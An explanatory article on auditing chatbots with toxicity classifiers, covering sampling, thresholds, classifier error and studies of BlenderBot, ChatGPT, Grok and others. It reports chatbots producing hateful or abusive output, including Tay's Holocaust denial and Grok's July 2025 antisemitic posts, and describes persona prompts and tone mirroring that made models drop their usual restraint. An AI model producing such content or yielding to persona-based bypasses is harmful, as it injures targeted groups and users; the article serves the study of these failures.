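# Using toxicity classifiers to audit conversational AI systems

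## What a toxicity audit of a chatbot measures

A toxicity audit of a chatbot estimates how often it writes something rude, disrespectful, hateful or threatening, and compares that rate with a chosen limit. A widely used chatbot produces far more text than any team of people could read, so auditors use a toxicity classifier, a program that gives a text a toxicity score or label, for most of the reading. Companies run these audits on their own products, and researchers and outside auditors also run them on products made by others.

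Toxicity has no single definition. The best-known one comes from *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the public page for Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, used a different classifier, trained to catch anything unsuitable for a friendly chat with a stranger. It flagged a chatbot for remarking that it was "more of a whiskey guy". Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it attacks people over characteristics such as race or religion, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, complain that researchers often use toxicity scores to measure it. The choice of classifier also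 affects the results, and *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, reports substantially different toxicity rates from two classifiers. A toxicity rate is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the classifier's name and definition.

An auditor also needs to specify whether the audit covers the language model alone or the deployed system. The deployed system is the product that users talk to, which includes the model, its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), filters, memory and interface. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) makes a similar distinction and warns that an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product. Toxicity rates can also differ between the two, because a filter can stop a toxic draft before any user sees it.

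If a product already screens its replies with the same classifier that the auditor plans to use, it will have removed every reply the audit could flag. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) warns that such a system "will appear to be perfect" and recommends using human judges in those cases.

An audit is a systematic check of a system against a stated criterion, with a result that someone can act on. It is internal if the provider runs it and external if an outsider does. *AI auditing* (2024) also requires independence, though a team inside the company can qualify if it is separate enough from the people who built the system. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system behave badly. A red team can succeed by finding one vile reply, but an auditor who wants a rate also needs to know how many replies were not vile.

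### One reply, from conversation to verdict

Suppose a company's chatbot helps people with their writing. A user pastes in a poem and asks for an opinion, and the chatbot answers, "Only an idiot would rhyme 'love' with 'glove' and call it finished." This example and its figures are invented, but the six steps are those of a real audit: sample, score, apply a threshold, count, estimate a rate, and compare it with a criterion.

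The auditor first draws 10,000 replies at random from everything the chatbot wrote in one week, and the remark about the poem happens to be among them. The final number will therefore describe one week of this product's replies to its actual users. A different way of sampling can give a very different number. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had people label comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Among comments picked at random, 0.9 percent were personal attacks. Among comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for such attacks, the figure was 16.9 percent. Both figures are correct, but only the first estimates how common personal attacks are across Wikipedia's discussion pages.

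Next, the auditor sends each reply to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The poem remark gets 0.84. Depending on the classifier, the score may be based only on the reply, not on the poem or what the user asked for.

The auditor has set a threshold of 0.7, the score at or above which a reply counts as toxic, and so flags the remark about the poem. With a threshold of 0.9, the remark would have passed. The scores don't determine which threshold to use, and studies vary. Wulczyn and his co-authors used 0.425 for their own classifier, while *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used 0.5 with Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as a common choice that researchers often don't report.

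The auditor then counts the flagged replies. The classifier has flagged 179 of the 10,000, including the remark about the poem. The count does not reflect a flagged reply's wording or severity, so a jibe about a rhyme adds one to the total, just as a death threat would.

The classifier flagged 179 of 10,000 replies, a flag rate of 1.79 percent. This can differ from the prevalence, the true share of replies in the defined set that are toxic, which is what the audit is meant to estimate. Estimating prevalence from the flag rate requires correcting for the classifier's mistakes and accounting for sampling error.

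The last part of the audit is the criterion, which here is the company's public promise that no more than 1.5 percent of replies will be toxic. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) holds that the conditions of an audit must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion, from evidence the auditor can actually obtain, on whether the system meets the criterion. A numerical limit allows this, unlike a promise of "respectful conversation", provided everyone agrees on the classifier's definition of toxicity and on the set of replies. Judged by the flag rate alone, the writing chatbot exceeds the 1.5 percent limit.

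### When a flag is wrong

Whether it has really broken its promise depends on how many of the 179 flags are correct. The classifier can flag harmless replies and miss toxic ones. The remark about the poem is a true positive because it is toxic and the classifier flagged it. If the chatbot told a programmer to "kill the parent process and its orphaned children", which is ordinary software advice, a flag would be a false positive. A reply such as "I'm sure this is the best someone like you can manage" is insulting but contains no rude words, and it is a false negative if the classifier doesn't flag it. A harmless reply about commas that isn't flagged is a true negative.

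Suppose that careful human readers went through all 10,000 replies and sorted them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Not toxic | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The table gives three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of truly toxic replies that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-toxic replies that it leaves unflagged, here 9,801 of 9,900, or 99 percent. Prevalence is the share of all replies that are truly toxic, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. The chatbot therefore meets the promised standard, although the flag rate suggested that it did not.

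More than half of the flags in the table are mistakes, even though the classifier correctly labels 99 percent of harmless replies. Harmless replies outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on harmless replies produces more flags than a high detection rate on toxic ones. A chatbot that never wrote anything toxic would still get about 100 flags from this classifier, and doubling the true toxicity rate from 1 to 2 percent would raise the flag rate by less than half, from 1.79 to 2.58 percent. An auditor normally sees only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the rest, people have to read at least some of the replies, including unflagged ones.

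Real classifiers have been worse than the invented one at catching toxic text and better at sparing harmless text. Wulczyn and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 63 percent and a specificity of 99.66 percent at their chosen threshold. If 0.9 percent of comments are attacks, a sample of 10,000 contains about 90. The classifier would catch 57 of them, miss 33, and wrongly flag 34 harmless comments. More than a third of its 91 flags would be wrong, but the total would almost equal the number of attacks, because Wulczyn and colleagues chose the threshold at which false positives and false negatives cancel out. They then checked that the estimates also held up for different years and different kinds of user.

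Setting the threshold so that misses and false alarms cancel out works well for estimating the rate of attacks, but not for deciding whether a particular comment is an attack. The right threshold also depends on how common attacks are, so an auditor can't simply reuse the Wikipedia threshold for a chatbot. If attacks were half as common, the misses would halve while the false alarms stayed nearly the same, and the count would be too high.

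### From comment sections to chatbots

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, who worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, wanted to measure how much abuse Wikipedia's editors suffered from one another, rather than audit a machine. Paid annotators labelled about 116,000 comments, with at least ten people judging each one. The researchers trained a classifier on those labels and ran it over 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, which would have been too expensive to label by hand. By their measurements, the classifier did about as well as the pooled judgement of three annotators. Perspective API grew out of this collaboration and opened in 2017. Publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

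Chatbots had also begun to produce toxic text. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American and learned from the people who talked to it. Users began teaching it racist and sexist slogans, and Microsoft shut it down 16 hours later, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Many of the offensive tweets repeated what users had told Tay to say, but it wrote some without being told to repeat anything. For example, when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

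Around 2020 researchers began to point the comment classifiers at text that machines had written. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, had five language models continue them, and scored the results with Perspective API. They relied on a classifier because the scale of the work, which included scoring at least 80 gigabytes of text, ruled out human labelling. Their main finding was that harmless openings were no protection. Given 25 tries at an opening that Perspective API had itself scored as non-toxic, the models produced at least one toxic continuation between 44 and 60 percent of the time. (That is a much laxer test than asking what share of single replies is toxic, and the two kinds of figure should not be compared.)

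They also checked the classifier's results against their own judgment. They agreed with it on 88 percent of human-written web texts and 80 percent of texts from the model GPT-2. Each check used only a hundred texts, so the gap could be partly chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a tool built for human comments works equally well on machine-written text.

In the same period, Xu and colleagues at Facebook applied such classifiers to chatbot replies. By 2026, Hartmann and colleagues had counted 61 papers that used Perspective API to evaluate language models in benchmarks, audits or red teaming. Jigsaw is closing Perspective API on 31 December 2026. Alternatives include the open classifier Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, and guard models, which are language models trained to label messages as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

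The approach caught on because it is cheap and fast, works at any scale, and requires no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that providers usually keep secret. Perspective API was free and answered in about a tenth of a second. An auditor can score millions of replies and find behaviour too rare to show up in a few hundred. An outsider only needs to be able to talk to the product and save its answers.

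A fixed classifier gives the same text the same score every time, even when that score is wrong, whereas the ten annotators who read each Wikipedia comment often disagreed with one another. But classifiers don't always stay fixed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without publishing a log of the changes, so it could score the same text differently a year later.

### Three questions that a toxicity rate can seem to answer

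The audit of the writing chatbot addressed only how often the system is toxic in ordinary use. It did not address whether someone can make it toxic or whether it is safe, and those questions can have quite different answers. Someone who reads that a chatbot is toxic in 1 percent of its replies may take the figure as an answer to any of the three.

Xu's team tested one chatbot, a version of Facebook's BlenderBot, in two ways. When it continued friendly small talk between paid volunteers, a classifier flagged 1.8 percent of its replies. When it continued conversations in which people had tried to goad chatbots into offensive remarks, human judges found only 55 percent of its replies acceptable. Part of this difference may come from the switch to human judges, who notice offences that a classifier misses. Comparing two chatbots on the same tests avoids that problem. A related chatbot, trained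 only on Reddit discussions, had 8.1 percent of its replies flagged in friendly conversation, more than four times the first chatbot's rate, but did about equally well under provocation, with 57.2 percent acceptable. The flag rates in friendly conversation therefore gave almost no indication of how either chatbot would respond to provocation.

Ordinary use also varies. On conversations from Reddit, where people are ruder, the same classifier flagged 10 percent of the more polite chatbot's replies. A random sample is a poor way to find out what an attacker could achieve. If one user in a million knows the prompt that makes a chatbot abusive, 10,000 randomly drawn replies will almost certainly include no abusive reply from that prompt.

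Safety covers more than toxicity. Dinan and colleagues distinguish between chatbots that produce offensive content themselves, which they name after Tay, chatbots that go along with a user's offensive statements, and chatbots that give bad advice in dangerous situations, for instance about medicines. The reply "I agree with you!" is polite, and is objectionable only if it answers a hateful message. Tay's answer about the Holocaust also contained no insult or swear word. A reply can also be toxic without being unsafe. A user who asks the writing chatbot to mock a poem as cruelly as it can will receive a toxic reply, and may be delighted with it.

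## Where the scored conversations come from and what audits have found

A toxicity rate applies only to the conversations it was measured on, as Xu's team found when it switched its more polite chatbot from friendly small talk to Reddit conversations. To interpret the rate, readers need to know who was talking to the chatbot and why.

Auditors have collected conversations in different ways. Some send every chatbot the same fixed prompts, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't reflect how people actually use chatbots. Others reuse comments that people wrote to each other on forums. Logs of people using chatbots are closer to ordinary use, but they make it harder to compare products fairly, because each product's users may want different things.

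### Half-sentences from the web

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed set of 100,000 sentence openings that later researchers reused. They used Perspective API to score sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the API's scale. They then cut each sentence in two and kept the first half as the prompt.

Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so RealToxicityPrompts, which drew equally from each quarter of the toxicity scale, contains far more of them than a random sample would. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or higher. Only about 22 percent of the prompts did, because each prompt is the first half of a sentence and the toxic part was usually in just one half. The closest real application, and the one Gehman and colleagues had in mind, is autocomplete, where software finishes what a person has begun to type,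 but no group of autocomplete users writes in these proportions.

The team's measure, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, is just as hard to apply to ordinary use. For GPT-2 it was 48 percent on the non-toxic prompts and 88 percent on the toxic ones, but such figures are consistent with a wide range of rates of toxicity per continuation. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a model that wrote something toxic in only 2.6 percent of its continuations would reach 48 percent over 25 tries, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48. If instead 48 percent of the prompts drew a toxic continuation every time and the rest never did, 48 percent of all continuations would be toxic.

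RealToxicityPrompts works better for comparing models, or versions of one model, because they all get the same prompts. Gehman and colleagues used it to test remedies on GPT-2. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the 48 percent to 43 percent, while further training on non-toxic web text lowered it to 23 percent. As long as the classifier stayed the same between tests, this is good evidence that the training worked better than the word ban, however odd the prompts were.

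### Forum comments as messages to a chatbot

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2022) sent chatbots comments that people had posted on forums. They drew a million comments from /pol/, 4chan's notoriously abusive board for political discussion, and a million from four Reddit communities about politics, world news, films and funny posts. They kept only comments of 5 to 20 words. They sent each comment to two freely available chatbots, a small version of BlenderBot and a larger one called TwitterBot, and used Perspective API to score both the comment and the reply, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity.

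Adding up their results gives the share of all replies that the classifier flagged:

| Source of the comments | BlenderBot (small) | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, /pol/ | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Reddit, politics | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Reddit, world news | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Reddit, funny posts | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Reddit, films | 1.0% | 1.9% |

BlenderBot's rate was almost nine times as high on /pol/ as on the film discussions. It was higher than TwitterBot's on /pol/ but lower on every Reddit community, so an auditor who tested only one forum would have ranked the two chatbots differently depending on which forum they chose.

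Si and colleagues were especially interested in toxic replies to non-toxic comments. On /pol/, these made up 5.21 percent of all exchanges with BlenderBot and 2.68 percent of those with TwitterBot. With BlenderBot, they were more common than exchanges in which both the comment and the reply were toxic (3.17 percent), because far more of the comments were non-toxic. Any given toxic comment was still more likely to get a toxic reply. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 11.3 percent of toxic comments and 7.3 percent of non-toxic ones. The gap was much wider for TwitterBot, at 15.3 and 3.7 percent.

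"Non-toxic" here means only that a comment scored below 0.5. One example in the paper, a comment asking whether a man is "really a Jew or not", scored 0.491, and BlenderBot answered it with open hatred. Many of the non-toxic comments that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot were about race, gender or politics, and a reader might not have called them harmless. On the film discussions, where loaded questions are presumably rarer, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only about one in 190 non-toxic comments. The finding still matters because a filter that blocks toxic messages from users would have let all of these comments through.

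The study therefore measured how two chatbots would have answered forum users who were speaking to one another. People may talk quite differently to a machine. The study also gave each chatbot one comment at a time, with no earlier conversation, so it could not detect a chatbot that becomes toxic only after several messages.

### ChatGPT in character

A year later, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a commercial model that millions of people were using. They accessed it in March 2023 through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build their own products on the model and write its system prompt. The researchers used the system prompt to tell the model to speak exactly like a particular person. They tried 90 personas, including politicians, dictators, athletes, ordinary names, and bare descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person".

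They then asked each persona to say something about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and had it continue 2,000 of Gehman's half-sentences. This gave them more than half a million replies. Most requests about the subjects were worded negatively, such as "Say something bad about" a given country. The researchers made each request five times, took the highest Perspective API score of the five replies, and averaged these maximums.

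The model's average toxicity score was 0.11 without a persona and 0.62 as "a bad person". Dictator personas averaged 0.40 and businessperson personas 0.15. The model also refused less often in character, complying with 96 percent of requests for toxic remarks as "a bad person", compared with 13 percent without a persona.

These figures are average scores, not toxicity rates, so 0.62 doesn't mean that 62 percent of replies were toxic. Taking the worst of five replies raises every average, and so does the wording of the request. Across the personas, the average was 0.28 when the request was to say something bad and 0.17 when it was just to say something. Even with the neutral wording, more than 8 percent of responses scored above 0.5. The dictator personas' average fell from 0.40 to 0.16 when they continued half-sentences instead of disparaging a country or a religion, although part of that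 drop comes from scoring a single continuation rather than the worst of five replies.

Deshpande and colleagues therefore measured how toxic a developer could make the model, and said little about what someone using the ordinary ChatGPT website in March 2023 would have seen. Two deployed products can run on the same model and differ only in their system prompts, yet one can be far more toxic, so auditors can't assume that their findings about one apply to the other.

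OpenAI and its competitors have replaced their models of 2022 and 2023, so none of these numbers describes a current chatbot. The choice of conversations still affects an audit's result, and that effect is harder to see when the conversations come from real users.

### Logs from free chatbots

For most of the time since ChatGPT appeared, companies have kept their conversation logs private, so researchers who wanted logs had to offer their own chatbot. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public web page and let anyone use them for free, without an account, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Detoxify flagged 3.91 percent of the chatbot's replies and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5.18 percent, but only 2.5 percent of replies were flagged by both.

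These real users were not a cross-section of ChatGPT's users. The page was on a site for software developers, and links to it circulated on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid on a service that requires registration. Of the user messages that OpenAI's service flagged, 88.5 percent fell into its sexual category. If the flagged replies followed the same pattern, most of the 5.18 percent would be erotic writing, which an auditor studying rudeness, hatred and threats would want to exclude.

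A toxicity rate calculated over replies also gives more weight to heavy users. Zhao's team found that 211 users had pasted in the same prompt for getting around the model's restrictions 3,903 times, an average of more than 18 times each. The share of replies that are toxic can therefore differ greatly from the share of users who ever see a toxic reply.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a collection of a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models and compare them side by side. OpenAI's moderation service flagged at least one message, from the user or the chatbot, in 54,427 of the conversations, and 62 percent of those involved sexual content. Zheng and colleagues expected the true number to be higher because they found many potentially harmful conversations the service had missed.

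A later study of the same data, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe the models, with many hostile and explicit prompts near the start. People testing what a chatbot will refuse to say use it differently than they would at work. The study also notes an advantage of these logs. The same classifier scored all 25 models, so differences between models can't come from differences between classifiers.

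They can still come from differences between users, and Zheng's figures contain a striking case. The website offered two sizes of an open chatbot called Vicuna. The smaller one, which was the website's default, gave at least one flagged reply in 2.7 percent of its conversations. For the larger one the figure was 21.6 percent, so it looks eight times as toxic. But its users had sent a flagged message in 22.8 percent of their conversations, against 3.2 percent for the smaller one. For every 100 conversations with a flagged user message, the larger Vicuna had 95 with a flagged reply and the smaller one had 85. Most of the apparent difference between the chatbots was a difference between the people, or possibly the scripts, that were talking to them. (Zheng's team suspected that some visitors had submitted near-identical messages automatically.)

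### Five commercial products

Researchers at Indiana University built *ShareChat* from conversations that users had made public with the "share" buttons of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. These conversations took place under each company's own filters, system prompt and interface, which a stand-in website can't reproduce. The researchers found the links through the Internet Archive and collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. They scored the messages with the same two classifiers that Zhao's team used. The Detoxify figures leave out about 27 percent of the material because Detoxify doesn't cover every language.

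| Product | Conversations | Replies flagged by Detoxify | Replies flagged by OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 946 | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| All | 142,808 | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Detoxify rated Claude the most toxic of the five, while OpenAI's service rated Grok the most toxic, at twice Claude's rate. The results differ partly because the two classifiers work differently, as the next section explains, but several features of the sample make the Claude figure uncertain regardless of the classifier.

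Claude accounts for fewer than 1 percent of the conversations. Its 946 conversations contain roughly 3,700 replies in languages that Detoxify covers, and Detoxify flagged 6.4 percent of those replies, or about 240. These came from only 4.8 percent of Claude's conversations, or about 45 at most, so each flagged conversation had more than five flagged replies on average, compared with between two and three for Grok. Without a handful of long conversations, Claude's rate could have been much lower. Counting conversations with at least one flagged reply also changes the ranking under Detoxify, putting Grok, at 5.2 percent, above Claude.

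Detoxify scores several kinds of toxicity separately, which gives some indication of what those conversations contained. Across users' and chatbots' messages combined, the Claude conversations had the highest average score for obscenity of all five products and the lowest for identity attacks. This pattern would fit a small group of users writing profane or explicit fiction, though averages can't confirm it.

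The five products might also rank differently at a higher threshold. The researchers counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, a value they took from Zhao's team, who had chosen it after initial experiments. Detoxify's makers recommend 0.9 for general toxicity. The lower threshold may still be reasonable, because when Zhao and colleagues read messages that only one of their two classifiers had flagged, they judged most of them to be truly toxic. This suggests that a stricter setting would have missed many toxic messages.

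The Indiana researchers think that users mostly share conversations they find appropriate or valuable. They take the overall rate of 3.2 percent under OpenAI's service as a sign of this, since it is lower than the 5.18 percent for *WildChat* and the 4.12 percent for the model-comparison website, although the 4.12 percent comes from a sample of only 1,000 examples that Zhao's team rescored. People also share a chatbot's reply because it is outrageous, which would raise the rate. Grok's users might do this more than Perplexity's because Grok has close ties to a social network, but there isn't enough data to tell. The periods covered also differ by product. The ChatGPT conversations begin in May 2023 and the Grok ones in December 2024, while the Claude ones have no dates.

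### Toxic users and toxic replies

The Vicuna figures suggest that users have a large effect on how toxic a chatbot looks. *ShareChat* tested this within each product. For each conversation, it averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and, separately, those of the chatbot's replies. It then used a rank correlation to measure whether conversations that ranked high on one average also ranked high on the other. A correlation of 0 would mean no connection, and 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66 for all five products and both classifiers.

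The researchers conclude that more toxic users draw more toxic replies. That probably explains part of the correlation, but it would also appear for more ordinary reasons. If a user asks for the punctuation in an angry letter to be corrected, the reply will contain the same angry letter. In a conversation about a murder trial, both the user and the chatbot use violent words. A rank correlation also gives as much weight to small differences between two harmless conversations as to the difference between a harmless one and a very toxic one. Under Detoxify, ChatGPT's rank correlation is 0.66, but its standard (Pearson) correlation, which depends more on the high scores, is 0.30.

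A product's rate in logs like these depends partly on what its users ask for. Perplexity had the lowest rate under both classifiers, and 63 percent of its users' requests were for information, which gives a chatbot little reason to swear. Its low rate may be due as much to these requests as to its safety training.

The data allow a rough check on whether Grok's replies scored worse than Gemini's because its users wrote more toxic messages. OpenAI's service flagged 4.0 percent of messages from Grok's users and 3.8 percent from Gemini's, but it flagged 6.3 percent of Grok's replies and 3.7 percent of Gemini's. The small difference between the users' messages can't easily explain the larger one between the replies. The two groups may still have asked for different things in equally mild words, since a polite request for a savage joke would not raise the user's score. A firmer test would send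 the same user messages to both products, which would mean returning to fixed prompts.

### Grok's public replies on X

Grok also replies to people publicly on X (formerly Twitter), where users can tag the @grok account in a discussion. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts, including those by human participants, from 182,707 such discussions between March and early October 2025. Many of the discussions were political arguments in which someone had asked Grok to referee.

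Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 percent. In *ShareChat*, the same classifier flagged 3.7 percent of Grok's replies, about forty times the rate. Grok may behave differently in public, where its replies also tend to be short. But the teams also used different thresholds for general toxicity. Migliarini's team followed the recommendations of Detoxify's makers and required a score above 0.9, while the *ShareChat* team required 0.1. Because both the setting and the threshold differed, the two figures can't show whether Grok is more polite on X than in private conversations.

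Of the 366 flagged replies, 150 counted as obscene, 117 as toxic in general, 63 as insulting and 36 as sexually explicit. None counted as a threat or as an attack on somebody's identity, such as their race or religion, but the labeling method could have missed some. Each reply got only one label, because the program checked the specific categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first whose threshold the reply met. Obscenity came before threats and identity attacks and had a lower threshold, 0.6 rather than 0.9, so a reply that combined swearing with a racist attack could have counted only as obscene.

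Three annotators read all 366 flagged replies, along with the discussions that led to them, to find out what had prompted the toxicity. Grok rarely became toxic without encouragement. In some cases a user had asked it to play a character, which the team calls persona adoption. For instance, one user asked Grok to translate an Indian message of sympathy for flood victims in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added curse words, and it did. In other cases Grok copied the user's way of speaking, which the team calls tone mirroring. After a user swore at it, Grok gave a factual explanation, in equally foul language, of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water.

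Deshpande and colleagues had used dictator personas to show that a persona in the system prompt could make a model toxic. In the replies on X, ordinary users got a similar effect with a request in a public post. Migliarini and colleagues treat this as a sign of shallow safety training, since the request to play a part seems to override the usual restraint. A user who asks for curse words and gets them arguably has no complaint, although other people in the discussion may have one.

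This method can't measure how often such requests succeed. The annotators read only replies that Detoxify had flagged, so they never saw the cases in which a user asked for an abusive character and Grok declined or played the part without being abusive. If 50 users got a toxic reply, the flagged replies would look the same whether 50 users had asked or a thousand.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

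Grok's best-known failure came on 8 July 2025, midway through the period these data cover, when it posted a series of antisemitic remarks on X. The BBC's *Musk's AI firm deletes posts after chatbot praises Hitler* describes screenshots in which Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with supposed "anti-white hate". Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) adds that Grok called itself "MechaHitler", drew attention to a user's Jewish surname, and wrote a poem in Turkish that threatened Turkey's president. Migliarini's team counted no identity attacks or threats, although these posts include both in the ordinary sense of the words.

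xAI, the company that makes Grok, gave its own account a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update had accidentally brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed active for 16 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the rest of the statement on his blog. By running experiments on the instructions, xAI had traced the behaviour to a few lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to work out the tone and language of a post and to reflect them in its reply.

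That second instruction describes tone mirroring, which Migliarini's annotators found behind many of the toxic replies. xAI says it once instructed Grok to do this. That doesn't explain the mirroring in other months, when the old instructions should not have been active. xAI was also explaining its own failure, and outsiders could not repeat its experiments. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a different change. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had told Grok in its public instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

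Sampling may partly explain why a collection of Grok's replies that includes July 2025 contains no identity attacks. The team normally collected up to 300 discussions per six-hour block, but in July and early August it cut this to about 150 while it adjusted its software. At the lower rate, sixteen hours would yield roughly 400 discussions, with about 900 replies from Grok if they matched the average for the whole collection.

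The chance that a sample of 900 replies would include any antisemitic ones depends on how common they were, which nobody outside xAI knows. If they made up 1 percent of Grok's replies in those hours, the sample should have included about nine, and the chance of it including none would be tiny. If they made up 0.1 percent, the team would have had about a 40 percent chance of missing them all, compared with 17 percent at the usual sampling rate. The reduced sampling could therefore explain their absence only if they were rare even at the height of the episode. The team also notes that its way of finding discussions may favour controversial ones, which would have made the antisemitic replies easier to catch.

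Deletion is another possible explanation, because xAI removed offensive posts soon after they appeared and researchers can only collect what is still online. Migliarini and colleagues started from Grok's replies and worked back to the posts before them, so a deleted reply would often have left no trace. They acknowledge the general problem and call their 0.09 percent a conservative lower bound. The dataset records how many posts are missing from each discussion, so an unusually high number of missing posts on 8 July would support this explanation.

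Or perhaps some of the posts are in the collection and Detoxify didn't flag them. The remark that "Hitler would have called it out and crushed it", which Semafor quotes, contains no swearword or slur and might well score below 0.9. Grok also insulted a Polish politician, and Polish is not among the seven languages the team describes using Detoxify for. A post that mixed antisemitism with obscenity could have received the obscene label. Scoring the surviving screenshots with the same settings would be a fairly quick way to check whether Detoxify could have flagged these posts.

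These explanations are compatible, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Even a complete collection and a perfect classifier would barely have changed the overall rate. If 10 percent of those 900 replies had been toxic, they would have added 90 flags and raised the seven-month rate from 0.09 to 0.11 percent.

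## How classifiers score a reply and which replies they misjudge

Whether Detoxify could have flagged Grok's remark about Hitler depends on what it learned to treat as toxic. Other tools learned different standards, and auditors can choose from four types of tool. Comment classifiers, such as Perspective API and Detoxify, learn from comments that people have labelled. Moderation endpoints, such as OpenAI's, are online services that check text against a company's list of harms. Guard models take a written policy along with the text. LLM judges are general language models that an auditor prompts to rate or label replies.

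### Comment classifiers

Jigsaw's Perspective API is the best documented of these tools. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) used interviews and Jigsaw's public documents to work out how the company built it. Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment without seeing the conversation it came from, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The workers also marked whether the comment was insulting, threatening, obscene, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity, and Jigsaw used those answers as training data for separate scores.

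Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment requires it to be both rude and likely to drive someone away. The instructions to the workers were broader, covering any comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or give up on sharing their views.

If the writing chatbot says, "That's a damn silly rhyme and I love it," the reply is slightly rude but wouldn't drive anyone away, so it could count as toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition. "Most people who write like this never get published" is polite but could make a beginner give up, so it too could count as toxic only under the instructions. Perspective learned from the instructions, which are broader, so a rate measured with it may overstate toxicity as Jigsaw publicly defines it.

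Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity reliably drives people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. Asking whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion suits chatbots even less well, since the raters were judging comments that people had written to one another. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to mock a poem is unlikely to leave because it complied.

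Jigsaw's early model scored a comment by the words it contained, ignoring their order. Later versions represented each word as a list of numbers that partly captured its meaning. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single multilingual model that processes characters rather than whole words. It did better than the alternatives tested on disguised spellings, hateful emoji and text that mixes languages.

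An auditor sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and, if requested, scores for insult, threat and the other attributes. The score doesn't account for who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. It depends only on the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say is missing from the published documentation.

Detoxify takes the same kind of input and gives the same kind of output, but auditors can download it and run it themselves, so their copy won't change unless they change it. Unitary, the company that made it, trained it on comments from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised, so it inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. According to its documentation, it tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Much of what it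 flagged in Grok's replies on X was swearing.

### Moderation endpoints

OpenAI's developer guide lists 13 categories for its moderation endpoint, including harassment, hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and advice on committing crimes, but none for toxicity. For each category, the endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no decision. It also returns an overall flag if it classifies the text as potentially harmful.

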